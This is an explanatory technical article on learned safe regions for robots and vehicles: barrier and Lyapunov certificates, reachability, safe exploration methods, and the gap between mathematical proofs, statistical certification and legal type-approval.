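# Learned safe regions as deployment safety envelopes for robots and vehicles

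## What is a safe region, and what does it mean to certify one?

A safe region is a set of states from which a machine can avoid failure indefinitely by following a known rule for choosing its actions. The mathematics goes back to the 1940s, and engineers have since applied it to aircraft, cars and walking robots. They now also use it in machine learning, because a robot that learns by trial will eventually try something from which it cannot recover unless it is confined to states where recovery is still possible. Designers can compute a small initial region, let the robot learn inside it, and enlarge it as data come in. They can also keep the region after training to limit what the robot does in deployment. Whether it is fit for that use depends on what its guarantee covers, which is often less than the word "safe" suggests.

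### A car that can still stop

A car is driving straight at an obstacle on a dry road. It is *d* metres away, travels at *v* metres per second and can brake at *a* metres per second squared. Stopping takes a distance of v²/(2a), so the car can avoid a collision only if *d* is at least that large. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with *a* = 8 m/s², the stopping distance is 25 m. A car 24 m away at the same speed has not yet collided, but no driver or computer can prevent the collision, because even under full braking the car reaches the obstacle at 4 m/s.

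The car's state is the set of numbers that describe it at an instant, here d and v. Its dynamics are the rules for how the state changes when the car takes an action. In this example, the distance d shrinks at rate v, and the speed v falls at the rate the car brakes. A policy is a rule, learned or designed, that chooses an action based on the state. One good policy for this purpose is to brake as hard as possible until the car stops, then stay put.

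The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at this instant. For the car, it is d ≥ 0. The safe region is the smaller set d ≥ v²/(2a), where the car can still stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which is inside the constraint set but outside the safe region. The difference is easier to miss for a walking robot or a drone than for a car, because no formula gives the point after which failure is unavoidable. A sensor that checks only whether the machine has broken a rule will raise the alarm too late.

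The safe region is safe because it is forward invariant, meaning that a trajectory that starts in the set never leaves it. For the car, let the margin m = d − v²/(2a) be the gap that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. Under full braking, d and v²/(2a) both fall at rate v, so m stays constant. A car that starts with m ≥ 0 therefore keeps m ≥ 0 until it stops.

A safe region depends on the policy. If the car's software never brakes harder than 3 m/s², for the comfort of its passengers, its safe region at 20 m/s begins about 67 m from the obstacle. At 40 m, the car would hit the obstacle under this policy but would stop in time with full braking. The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one policy can keep the machine inside the constraint set forever. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) identifies it with the largest safe set. For this car the kernel is d ≥ v²/(2a),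 because no policy can stop the car in a shorter distance than full braking. The kernel is a property of the machine and its constraints, so worn tyres shrink it and room to steer around the obstacle would enlarge it, but changing the software does not change it. Any region that engineers certify for a particular policy lies inside the kernel, as *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) notes for spacecraft-style attitude control. It usually lies well inside, since the exact kernel is hard to compute for a complicated machine.

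A region of attraction, by contrast, is specific to one policy. It consists of the states from which that policy brings the machine back to a chosen resting state, such as a pendulum balanced upright or a drone hovering at a fixed point. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) builds a learning method on this notion and states, "Safety is a property of states under a fixed policy." Retraining the policy changes the region of attraction, perhaps for the worse, even if the machine stays the same. A region of attraction serves as a safe region only where the whole path back stays within the constraint set. For example, a drone may be able to recover its hover after dropping two metres, but it would hit a table one metre below.

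### How engineers find the region

A certificate is a function or a set that comes with a proof, or with a statistical test, showing that a region is safe under stated assumptions. The oldest kind is the Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number resembling stored energy, zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else. If the policy makes this number fall at every moment, the machine moves toward rest and cannot return across a contour it has crossed, so every contour encloses a forward-invariant set. Hobbs and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A mass with position x₁ and speed x₂ must keep both between −1 and 1, and the policy applies an acceleration of −x₁ − x₂. For the function V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂², the rate of change is −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at rest. The contour V = 1 is an ellipse that fits inside the square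 of permitted states, so the ellipse is a safe region, covering about 69% of the square. Some of the states left out cannot be made safe, such as a mass at x₁ = 1 that is still moving outward. Others are safe but fall outside this ellipse, and the method usually leaves out some safe states in this way. There is no general recipe for finding a Lyapunov function, but for mechanical systems, physical energy is a sensible first guess.

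A barrier function h is non-negative on the safe region and negative outside it. The machine need not come to rest, as long as h never falls below zero. The mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed in the 1940s that, for a smooth enough h, this holds exactly when h is not decreasing anywhere on the region's edge. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes how that theorem led to the control barrier function, which also limits the machine's actions before it reaches the edge. At every state, some available action must keep the rate of change of h at or above −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. For the car, the margin m can serve as h. If the designer sets α(m) equal to m per second, the condition becomes a minimum braking rate of a(1 − m/v). At 20 m/s and 45 m from the obstacle, the car need not brake at all. At 35 m it must brake at 4 m/s² or harder,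 and at 25 m it must brake at the full 8 m/s². Ames and colleagues prefer this to a Lyapunov condition, which also prevents the machine from leaving any inner contour of the function once inside it, and so forbids many harmless actions. A safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes it if it would lead out of the region, can apply the barrier condition directly.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from the collision. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents the calculation as a game between two players. One chooses the machine's actions and tries to avoid the forbidden states, while the other chooses disturbances, such as gusts of wind, and tries to force the machine into them. Working backwards in time, a computer finds every state from which the disturbances can win. The remaining states form the safe region, and the solution also supplies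 a policy for staying there. For the car, the calculation gives the margin m again, as the closest the car comes to the obstacle under the best possible driving. If the disturbance can reduce braking by up to 2 m/s², the worst case is the full reduction all the time, and the safe distance at 20 m/s grows from 25 m to 33 m.

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write in their tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that reachability comes close to the largest safe region, whereas a barrier function generally captures only part of it and can be hard to construct for nonlinear machines. But reachability requires much more computation as the number of state variables grows, because the standard method solves an equation on a grid over all of them. With 100 grid points per variable, the car needs 10,000 points and a machine with six variables needs a trillion. Lin and Bansal (2023), in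 *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, consider grids impractical beyond about five variables, and a drone's state commonly has twelve.

### A region built for training

All of these calculations depend on the dynamics, which a learning machine does not fully know. It has to collect data, and doing so carelessly can damage the robot. Safe exploration means gathering data about unknown dynamics without violating the safety constraint. Suppose the engineers do not know how well the car brakes. They can assume a pessimistic 4 m/s², which puts the edge of the region at 50 m for a speed of 20 m/s, and test hard braking from much farther away. If the measurements support at least 7 m/s², the edge moves in to about 29 m. Throughout this process, the car keeps enough distance to stop at the braking rate assumed or measured so far.

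Berkenkamp and colleagues do this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. They also need a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast a function can change as its input changes, because without one they could not use measurements at one state to draw conclusions about the states next to it. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ, the estimated region lies inside the true region of attraction at every stage of learning. The theorem assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable and that learning starts from a policy that already works in a small neighbourhood of the resting state. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum, which never fell. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) applies the same principle, executing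 only policies from a pessimistic safe set, which can expand as data accumulate.

A safe region that has protected a machine during training is an obvious candidate for a deployment envelope, meaning the safe region as enforced in operation, together with the monitor and the fallback that enforce it. The region does nearly the same job in both settings. It marks the states from which the machine can recover, whether the proposed actions come from a half-finished policy that nobody trusts or a finished one that nobody can fully verify, especially if it is a large neural network. Hobbs and colleagues stress that engineers can update the main controller without repeating the safety verification, because that verification covers only the simpler mechanism that guards the controller.

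The region is safe only under a particular fallback policy, though, so developers who discard that policy at the end of training lose the guarantee. The guarantee also depends on the dynamics of the machine that produced the data. Data collected on a laboratory floor in spring may be a poor guide to how the machine will move in a loading bay in winter. Hobbs and colleagues warn that real systems generally deviate from their models, and that a guarantee derived from the model is invalid where the deviation is significant.

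### Three meanings of "certified"

Papers on this subject and the authorities that approve vehicles for the road both routinely refer to certified regions, but the term means different things in the two settings.

In control theory, "certified" most often means that somebody has proved a theorem about a model. The car's 25 m is certified in this sense. The proof covers every state in the region and all future time, but only for a two-equation model in which braking is instantaneous and always equals 8 m/s². The guarantee of Berkenkamp and colleagues is also of this kind, even though it is probabilistic, because they derived the 1 − δ from assumptions about the dynamics and the data, not by counting failures.

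In the statistical sense, certifying a region means using the number of failures in a sample to bound how much of the region is unsafe. Lin and Bansal start with a safe region learned by a neural network, which may contain mistakes. They draw N states at random from the region, simulate the machine from each one, and count the number k of runs that end in a violation. A formula based on the binomial distribution then turns N and k into a bound ε on the unsafe fraction of the region, at a confidence of 1 − β, where β is the chance of having drawn a misleadingly lucky sample. With no failures, the formula reduces to (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, so showing at 99.9% confidence that at most one state in a thousand is unsafe takes 6,905 runs without a violation. Simulation makes such large samples practical, and Lin and Bansal were able to use β = 10⁻¹⁶ for a problem with three cars avoiding each other. Tolerating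 a few failures in the sample let them raise the volume of the assured region from 0.56 to 0.81, but lowered the assured level of safety from 99.999% to 99.974%.

Such percentages can mislead because they refer to states drawn from a chosen distribution, and a car in traffic does not visit states according to that distribution. It may spend much of its time near the states where the failures occur. The runs are simulated, so the result is also subject to the simulation gap, the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the real machine does.

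Other statistical certificates bound the probability of staying within a set over time. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) shows how to find a set in which a system remains for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k, at a confidence of 1 − δ. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) With ε = 0.001 and ten steps per second, the guaranteed probability is 37% after 100 seconds and practically zero after an hour. The machine may be far safer than that, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. A successor, *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026), addresses this weakness. One of its lemmas gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)^K of reaching an inner target set within K steps, where K is fixed and does not grow with operating time.

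The third meaning is legal. The European Union (2024) defines type-approval as the procedure by which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component satisfies the relevant administrative provisions and technical requirements. Here, an institution certifies a product against a written standard. For passenger car brakes, that standard is the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023). The manufacturer sends drawings, a list of components and a representative vehicle to a technical service, which runs the tests. If the vehicle type meets the requirements, the authority must grant approval.

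A proof does not guarantee this approval. Suppose a car can brake at 8 m/s², but only through a single hydraulic circuit with no backup. The theorem about the 25 m holds for this car as long as the circuit works. The authority would still have to refuse approval, because the regulation requires a secondary braking system that can stop the car within a reasonable distance when the main one fails. The brakes must also withstand corrosion and ageing, and a red warning light must come on when part of a hydraulic transmission fails. The condition d ≥ v²/(2a) covers none of these requirements. For fully automated driving, manufacturers must also support their claims with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, run an audited safety management system, and keep monitoring the vehicles after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A mathematical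 proof could at most be one piece of evidence in the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Approval does not guarantee that the proof applies to the car either. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, the regulation's dry-road test requires a mean deceleration of 6.43 m/s² from 100 km/h. A car that only just passes needs about 31 m to stop from 20 m/s, even if its brakes act instantly. If the car's software relies on the safe region computed for a deceleration of 8 m/s², the software will let the car get within 25 m of an obstacle before braking fully. The car will then hit the obstacle at almost 9 m/s, even though it is approved and the proof contains no error.

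## How can a machine learn its safe region without leaving it?

A robot needs data from a state to tell whether the state is safe, but it may go there only if it already knows the state is safe. Most methods get around this by assuming that neighbouring states behave alike, so the robot can judge some states before visiting them.

These methods all follow the same loop. The robot starts in a small region that engineers already trust, usually because a simple hand-designed policy works there. It goes to the state in this region where its model is most uncertain, takes a measurement and updates the model, which reduces the uncertainty about that state and its neighbours. It then adds every state that would be safe even in the worst case consistent with the updated model, and repeats the process from the larger region.

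### One step outward

Jiang, Qian and Liu (2026), in *Proprioceptive Safe Active Navigation and Exploration for Planetary Environments*, use the loop to steer a simulated legged robot across loose soil. Such ground is hard to judge from camera images, and the Mars rover Spirit became trapped on terrain that looked harmless. The robot instead measures how strongly the soil resists each foot and converts this into an expected slip ratio. At 0, the robot advances as far as its legs should carry it, and at 1, its legs move but it stays in place. Jiang and colleagues set the limit at 0.5. A Gaussian process uses the measurements from scattered footfalls to build a map with an upper and a lower bound on the slip at every point.

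Suppose that the upper bound at some point is 0.3, and that slip changes by at most 0.1 per metre, which is the Lipschitz constant L. Slip can then rise by 0.2 before it reaches the limit, and it needs at least 2 m to do so:

radius = (limit − upper bound)/L = (0.5 − 0.3)/0.1 = 2 m

Every point within 2 m is therefore safe, although the robot has measured none of them. If more measurements lower the upper bound to 0.2, the radius grows to 3 m. A point on the edge of the circle might have a slip of exactly 0.5, so the same measurement cannot show that points farther out are safe. To continue, the robot has to walk outward and measure again.

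The choice of L strongly affects the result. Jiang and colleagues use 2 per metre, which cuts the radius in this example from 2 m to 10 cm, the width of one cell on their map. They took that value from the true slip map of the simulated terrain, which a robot on the Moon would not have. If engineers guess too low, the robot will walk onto ground that it has wrongly certified as safe, and if they guess much too high, it will hardly move. Jiang and colleagues recommend a cautious value based on prior knowledge of the terrain, although this slows expansion.

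### When the policy changes too

In the slip example, a state is a place, and one number determines whether it is safe. For a pendulum or a drone, safety also depends on where the machine goes next, and therefore on the policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues designed their 2017 method for this harder case, in which the machine learns its dynamics, policy and region of attraction together.

They split the dynamics into two parts:

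next state = prior model(state, action) + unknown error(state, action)

The prior model comes from physics, for example the equation of a pendulum with an estimated mass. A Gaussian process learns the model's error from noisy measurements of where the machine ended up. For each state and action, it predicts the next state μ with uncertainty σ. The central assumption is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within βσ of μ for all states, all actions and all stages of learning at once. δ is therefore the risk for the whole learning run and does not grow with each measurement.

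The multiplier is β = B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)), where s is the noise level of the measurements, γ is the most information the measurements so far could have provided about the unknown error, and B is a bound on how large and irregular that error can be. Engineers have to supply B before learning starts, so they need some knowledge of how wrong the prior model is.

The safety test uses a Lyapunov function V, which the theory takes as given. If V falls at every step from every state inside a contour V = c, the contour encloses a region of attraction. Since the next state is uncertain, the highest value that V might take there must be below its current value. That highest value is V(μ) + L_V βσ, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V.

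No computer can test infinitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues test a grid on which every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. They then need a margin to cover the states in between. Moving a distance τ away from a grid point changes V by at most L_V τ. It also changes the policy's action by at most L_π τ, and together these shift the next state by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, where L_π and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the policy and the dynamics. Multiplying that shift by L_V gives the largest change in V at the next state. The test at each grid point is therefore

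worst-case V at the next state < V now − [L_V L_f(1 + L_π) + L_V]τ

Suppose all three constants are 1 and τ is 0.01, so the margin is 0.03. At a grid point where V is 0.60, the model predicts a next value of 0.50. With β = 2 and σ = 0.04, the worst case is 0.58. That is below 0.60 but above the required 0.57, so the state fails. If new measurements halve σ, the worst case drops to 0.54 and the state passes, although the machine and the policy are the same. A policy that reacts sharply to small changes in the state has a large L_π, so it needs a larger margin or a finer grid.

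States very close to rest can never pass the check, because V there is smaller than the margin. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the initial region is safe. Outside that region, the computer raises c until some grid state inside the contour fails. A single failure on one side stops growth on all sides, because V fixes the contour's shape.

The practical algorithm repeats five steps:

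1. Train the policy on the current model. The training objective combines the predicted long-run cost with a penalty for states where the worst-case V does not fall far enough.
2. Find the largest c for which every grid state inside the contour passes the test under the new policy.
3. List the combinations of state and action, inside the contour, whose worst-case next state is also inside it.
4. Choose the combination with the widest uncertainty, and drive the machine to that state under the current policy.
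5. Take the action, measure where the machine ends up, and update the Gaussian process.

Step 3 allows actions that the policy would never choose. Suppose c is 1 and the machine is at a state where V is 0.6. An exploratory push with a worst-case next value of 0.9 moves the machine away from rest but keeps it inside the contour, where the policy can still bring it back. The machine can therefore disturb itself on purpose to learn how it responds. In practice, Berkenkamp and colleagues keep these pushes close to what the policy would do, because data on very different actions seldom help to enlarge the region.

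The safety argument does not require step 1 to succeed. Neural network training can go wrong, but step 2 recomputes the region for whatever policy it produces. If the region has shrunk, engineers can return to the previous policy, whose region they have already certified.

### What the theorems promise

Theorem 1 is the standard Lyapunov result for known dynamics. Theorem 2 extends it to the learned model. If every grid state inside a contour passes the test, then with probability at least 1 − δ, V falls from every state inside the contour, including those between the grid points. Theorem 3 covers policies that change. At every stage, the estimated region stays inside the true region for the policy then in use.

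Theorem 4 concerns exploration. Its first two parts state that the region remains valid while the machine collects data, and that no measurement takes the machine out of the region. The third part states that the machine makes progress, which Berkenkamp and colleagues define by comparison with an idealised learner. This learner starts from the same region, always finds the best policy, and can learn the next value of V to an accuracy ε anywhere it can safely go. After a finite number of measurements, the algorithm has explored at least as much as this learner. It never classifies as safe anything that the learner would reject if it could learn that value exactly.

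The machine needs enough measurements n for n/(β²γ) to exceed a threshold, which grows with the number of state-action pairs to explore and with 1/ε². Halving ε raises the threshold fourfold. Since β and γ also grow as data come in, the machine then needs at least four times as many measurements.

"Full exploration" in this sense can still leave out much of the viability kernel. The idealised learner has the same Lyapunov function and Lipschitz constants, so a badly shaped V limits it just as much. The theorem also assumes that the machine can reach every state in its region to measure there. It applies to an idealised version of the algorithm that finds the best policy each time, which is intractable in general. The five-step version keeps the safety guarantee but not the guarantee of progress.

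### Two simulated pendulums

The method builds on an earlier one for a fixed policy. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, tested the earlier method on a simulated 50 cm, 150 g pendulum balanced upright by a motor. The motor was too weak to recover from a tilt of more than 30 degrees. They deliberately designed the controller from a poor model that was linear, frictionless and 50 g too low in mass. The trusted region covered tilts of up to 5 degrees and speeds of up to 10 degrees per second.

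Because this was a simulation, the researchers could compute the true region of attraction and compare the estimates with it. The region calculated from the poor model alone included states from which the controller could not recover, and an engineer who trusted the model would have certified those states as safe. After 100 measurements, the learned region lay inside the true one. It was clearly smaller, partly because of the grid margin, and a finer grid would have enlarged it.

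In the 2017 experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues let the policy change as well. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each, and V was its predicted long-run cost. The prior model again had too low a mass and no friction, so the best policy for that model pushed the simulated pendulum too weakly and could recover only from small disturbances. After 50 measurements, the estimated safe region had grown substantially and still lay inside the true one. The new policy also brought the pendulum upright much better than the first, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

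The two experiments are good evidence that the loop can correct a wrong model without a failure. They are weaker evidence for the guarantee, because both runs fixed the confidence multiplier at 2 standard deviations and used local Lipschitz constants instead of the stricter values in the theorems. A pendulum also has only two state variables, which made a fine grid computationally feasible.

### Safe because it worked last time

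Racing engineers face the same circular problem. To model a car at high speed they need high-speed data, but driving that fast with a poor model is dangerous. *Learning Model Predictive Control with Error Dynamics Regression for Autonomous Racing* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) builds on a method that treats a state as safe if the car has already passed through it on the way to finishing a lap. The method needs neither a Lyapunov function nor a Gaussian process.

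Model predictive control plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first action of the plan and then plans again. A plan that looks excellent over that stretch can still end at a speed too high for the next bend. Learning model predictive control prevents this by requiring each plan to end at a state from an earlier completed lap. From there, the car could repeat its old actions and reach the finish. The first laps can come from a human driver or from a slow controller that follows the centre line. The controller also stores how long the car took to finish from each state, and it looks for the plan with the shortest total time to the finish. The car can therefore leave its earlier paths as long as it can rejoin one, and every completed lap adds new states to choose from.

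The argument holds only if the car responds to the same actions in the same way as before. Colder tyres or a damp track could change that response, and the method has no confidence bound to account for the difference. To make planning fast enough, Xue and colleagues also let a plan end anywhere among a group of nearby stored states, including at points in between where the car has never been. They acknowledge that this gives up the theoretical guarantee that the planner will always find another feasible plan.

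Xue and colleagues' own contribution is to the car's model. The older version of the method fits the whole model to nearby data, and too little data pulls the model's coefficients towards zero, which is disastrous for a car at speed. They instead fit only the error of a physics-based model, as Berkenkamp and colleagues do, so when data are scarce the correction shrinks to zero and the physics-based model remains. In simulation, Xue and colleagues gave the planner a tyre friction of 1.2 when the true value was 0.9, so it overestimated the car's grip. With the planner set to change its actions quickly, the older version left the track after six laps at one setting and four at another, while the new one completed all 20 at both.

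They also ran both versions on physical one-tenth-scale cars, with ten runs of up to 20 laps for each setting. Both versions completed 20 laps when each fit used data from a wide neighbourhood. When the neighbourhood was narrow and data were scarce, the older version lost control or left the track in five of its ten runs, and the new one did so in one. This gap could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally reliable, six failures in twenty runs would favour the new version at least this much about 7% of the time. The new version's one failure also happened while it was learning, and methods based on confidence bounds are meant to prevent such failures.

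Finally, Xue and colleagues put the new version, which no longer has the earlier version's guarantee, on a full-size IndyLights race car at the Putnam Park Road Course in Indiana. The car drove three laps along the centre line at 10 m/s to collect its first data, and then ten laps under the learning controller. It took the corners faster from lap to lap and moved closer to the edge of the track. They show the paths but give no lap times for this car, and they don't compare the controller with any other.

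### Getting there and getting back

A mobile robot must travel to a state to measure it, so methods for these robots add a state to the safe region only if the robot can reach it and return through safe states. For example, they exclude the floor of a crater, even if it is level and firm, when the only way in or out is a slope on which the robot would slide.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, apply both conditions on a map divided into cells. They mainly want to reduce computing time. The work of updating a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the data takes eight times the work, which is a burden for a rover with a small onboard computer. They replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements within a fixed distance of each cell. The computer keeps a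 few running sums per cell, and a new measurement changes only the sums nearby, so each update takes the same time however long the rover has been exploring.

The estimate that takes less computation averages over a distance λ, which adds an error of up to Lλ that more data cannot remove. In the experiments, L was 0.08 and λ was one cell, so a cell whose estimate lies within 0.08 of the limit cannot qualify as safe on its own measurements. Growing the region also takes more measurements than it would with a Gaussian process.

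Murali and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, on artificial grids and on a 40 × 40 map made from satellite data of Mars, where slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe. Exploring the Martian map took 0.79 seconds of computing, against 10.73 seconds for an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. The new method never entered an unsafe cell, while the earlier one did once. They also report that the new method certified nearly three times as many cells, 1,979 against 674, but the map has only 1,600 cells, so that comparison cannot be correct as stated.

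Their rover always arrives in the cell it chose, but a real one may skid into another. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires that every cell where the robot might land is safe, and that the robot can get back from each of them even if it skids again on the way. To find such cells, the algorithm starts with all cells that look safe, removes those from which every action either risks leaving the set or offers no route home, and repeats until there are none left to remove. The method assumes the probabilities of skidding are known and learns only which cells are dangerous.

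In a simulated test on a grid, a ground robot moved to the intended cell only 35% of the time and otherwise skidded into one of two cells diagonally ahead. Over 80 runs on eight maps, the robot always reached its goal and never broke the safety limit. An earlier method that ignores skidding broke the limit in 65% of runs.

The results were less clear-cut when the robot could be at any position instead of in a cell. The computer could no longer list every place the robot might land, so Shinde and colleagues dropped the requirement of a way back and approximated the rest. In 425 simulated runs per method, their robot broke the limit in 6.8% of runs, against 49.8% for the earlier method. It reached the goal in 70% and did neither in the remaining 23%. They attribute the violations mainly to poorly chosen settings of the Gaussian process. Narrowing the confidence bounds whenever the robot got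 stuck raised the success rate to 88%, but it also raised the violation rate to 9.9%. A method can therefore still be called "safe" after its designer has lowered the required confidence to help the robot make progress.

Their hardware tests used a robot arm, not a vehicle. The arm had to cross a table by pushing aside Pringles cans without tipping any of them too far. The cans held different amounts of rock and packing foam. The arm succeeded in both of the layouts they showed, while a controller that headed straight for the goal knocked cans over. In 55 simulated trials of a similar task, the violation rate was 3.6% or 0%, depending on how much randomness they set the method to allow for, compared with 50.9% for the version that allowed for none.

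### Choosing where to look

A robot that is only cautious can stall at the edge of its safe region. Jiang and colleagues tested four rules for choosing a walking robot's next target. A robot that walked straight to its goal got stuck in soft soil every time. A robot that always chose the certified point nearest the goal succeeded in two of three runs on smoothly varying terrain, and in none of three where the soil changed abruptly. It tended to stop at the edge of the certified ground, where it gathered no data that would let it go on.

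The two successful rules also account for how far the region might grow from each point on its edge, calculated from the lower bound on slip, the most optimistic value the data allow. Only the upper bound determines where the robot may step, so the robot can follow an optimistic estimate to a promising point on the edge without crossing it. Both rules reached the goal in all runs on both terrains. On the smooth terrain, the rule that weighed growth against distance averaged 112 seconds, and the rule that switched between the two aims averaged 209.

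Three runs per terrain are too few to measure reliability well, so these figures mainly illustrate the idea. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tried the system on a real robot, though their simulator uses soil properties measured on an artificial regolith. They expect noisier sensing on hardware to slow the expansion without making it unsafe. That is plausible if the Gaussian process represents the extra noise as uncertainty. But this would not help if the conversion from soil resistance to slip is wrong, as can happen on a type of ground for which nobody has calibrated it.

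### Checking the way back at every step

All the methods so far build up an explicit set of safe states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead keeps the trusted set fixed and uses the learned model to decide how far the machine may stray from it. The method starts with a simple fallback policy and a trusted set of states that this policy never leaves. Before each action of the learning policy, the computer predicts what would happen if the machine took that action and then switched to the fallback. If the machine is predicted to return to the trusted set within N steps without breaking a constraint, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback takes over at once.

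The Gaussian process supplies the uncertainty in these predictions. When data are few, the predicted paths spread widely, some cross a constraint, and the machine has to stay near states already known to be safe. As the model improves, the same action passes the check from states further out, so the usable region grows without anyone computing its boundary. The learning policy can be any neural network, because the proof depends only on the fallback and the predictions.

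Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the total probability of a violation is at most the sum of the risks allowed at each step. To keep the total below 1% over 1,000 steps, the designer can allow a risk of 1 in 100,000 per step. Over an hour at ten steps per second, the same 1% limit allows only about 3 in 10 million per step. The predictions then have to be right about extremely rare outcomes, which almost never appear in the data from a learning run.

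Goodall and Belardinelli report no constraint violations on simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. But their method can start only if someone has already found a fallback policy and proved that it keeps the machine within a safe set of states under any disturbance, even though the machine's dynamics are supposed to be unknown. Berkenkamp and colleagues similarly need an initial policy that works near the resting state. A rough linear model is enough to supply one for a pendulum, but finding that first region can be a large part of the work for a walking robot or a car in traffic.

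## How is a safe region found for machines with many state variables?

A grid works for a two-variable pendulum but soon becomes too large for machines with more variables. At 100 cells per variable, a machine with four variables needs 10⁸ cells. A drone usually has twelve variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, so it needs 10²⁴ cells. A computer that handles a billion cells per second would finish the first grid in a tenth of a second and the second in about 32 million years. Coarser cells don't solve the problem. With ten cells per variable, the drone still needs 10¹², and the margin that Berkenkamp and colleagues need for the states between grid points becomes ten times as large.

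Researchers often replace the grid with a neural barrier function, a network that takes a state and returns the barrier's value h. A network can accept twelve variables almost as easily as two. But training adjusts the network only at the states in its data, and no guarantee holds anywhere else, as Wang (2023) points out in *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers therefore have to check the trained network, and the available checks differ greatly in what they establish.

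### Training a network as a barrier

For a fixed policy, a barrier function has to meet three conditions:

1. h ≥ 0 at every state where the machine may start.
2. h < 0 at every state that breaks a safety rule.
3. From every state with h ≥ 0, the policy takes the machine to a next state with h ≥ 0.

The third condition, forward invariance, is the hardest to meet because it ties the value of h at each state to its value at another. A barrier used in a safety filter meets this condition if some available action keeps h from falling too fast.

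During training, the computer samples states and measures how much h breaks each condition. The loss is the sum of these amounts, and training adjusts h to reduce it. Suppose h is 0.2 at one state and −0.05 at the next, so the third condition fails by 0.05. Training can raise h at the second state, or it can push h below zero at the first, which removes that state from the region. It can nearly always shrink the region in this way, and designers often add a term to the loss that favours a large region.

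If the engineers know the dynamics, they can also label states in advance. Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, simulated a twelve-variable drone braking from each sampled state and labelled the state unsafe if the drone came too close to an obstacle. These labels are cautious because a drone that could not stop in time might still have been able to swerve.

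A random sample can easily miss the few states at which a nearly finished barrier still fails. Training programs therefore search for counterexamples, which are states that violate a barrier condition. In Wang's method, a verifier lists the parts of the state space where it cannot confirm the conditions, and training continues with extra data from those parts.

### Zero violations on four small tasks

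*Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2021) made this search part of a learning loop that improves the barrier, the dynamics model and the policy together. The machine starts with a policy that is safe but useless, such as one that only holds a pole up. In each round it collects data inside the current region, retrains the dynamics model, trains a new barrier for the current policy, and then improves the policy as far as the barrier allows. While collecting data, it uses the model to test several random variations of the policy's action and takes one that keeps h non-negative. If none does, it falls back on the certified policy.

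They built the first two conditions into the formula for the barrier:

h(s) = 1 − softplus(f(s) − f(s₀)) − B(s)

Here f is the neural network, s₀ is the starting state, and softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive. B is a simple hand-written function that is close to 0 at typical permitted states and above 1 at forbidden ones. At s₀, the softplus term is softplus(0) ≈ 0.69, so h is about 0.31. At any forbidden state, h is negative whatever the network computes. Training then only has to satisfy the third condition.

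To find the states where the predicted next value of the barrier function h is lowest, the program keeps a set of candidate states and moves them, partly by following the gradient and partly at random. The network changes little from one training step to the next, so each search can start where the last one ended. The loss also penalises the new barrier wherever it falls below the old one, which encourages the safe region to grow.

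Luo and Ma tested the method on two simulated machines with two to four state variables. One was a pendulum that had to stay within 1.5 radians (86°) of upright, either while balancing or while leaning as far as its motor could hold it. The other was a cart with a pole on it. The cart had to either travel as far as possible to one side without tilting the pole more than about 11°, or swing the pole widely without letting it pass 86°. In three of the four tasks, the best policy operates close to the safety limit.

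Luo and Ma's method had no violations in any task, over four runs of each. The four methods they compared it with had at least 80 unsafe runs on the simple pendulum and several hundred on some tasks, although one of them earned higher rewards on both cart tasks. Luo and Ma also tried a hand-made function that met the first two conditions but not necessarily the third. It led to many violations, which suggests that the learned barrier helped prevent them.

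Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, objected that Luo and Ma had used "only very low-dimensional state spaces". Luo and Ma had chosen small tasks to separate failures of the barrier from failures of the dynamics model, and they expected larger machines to need far more data.

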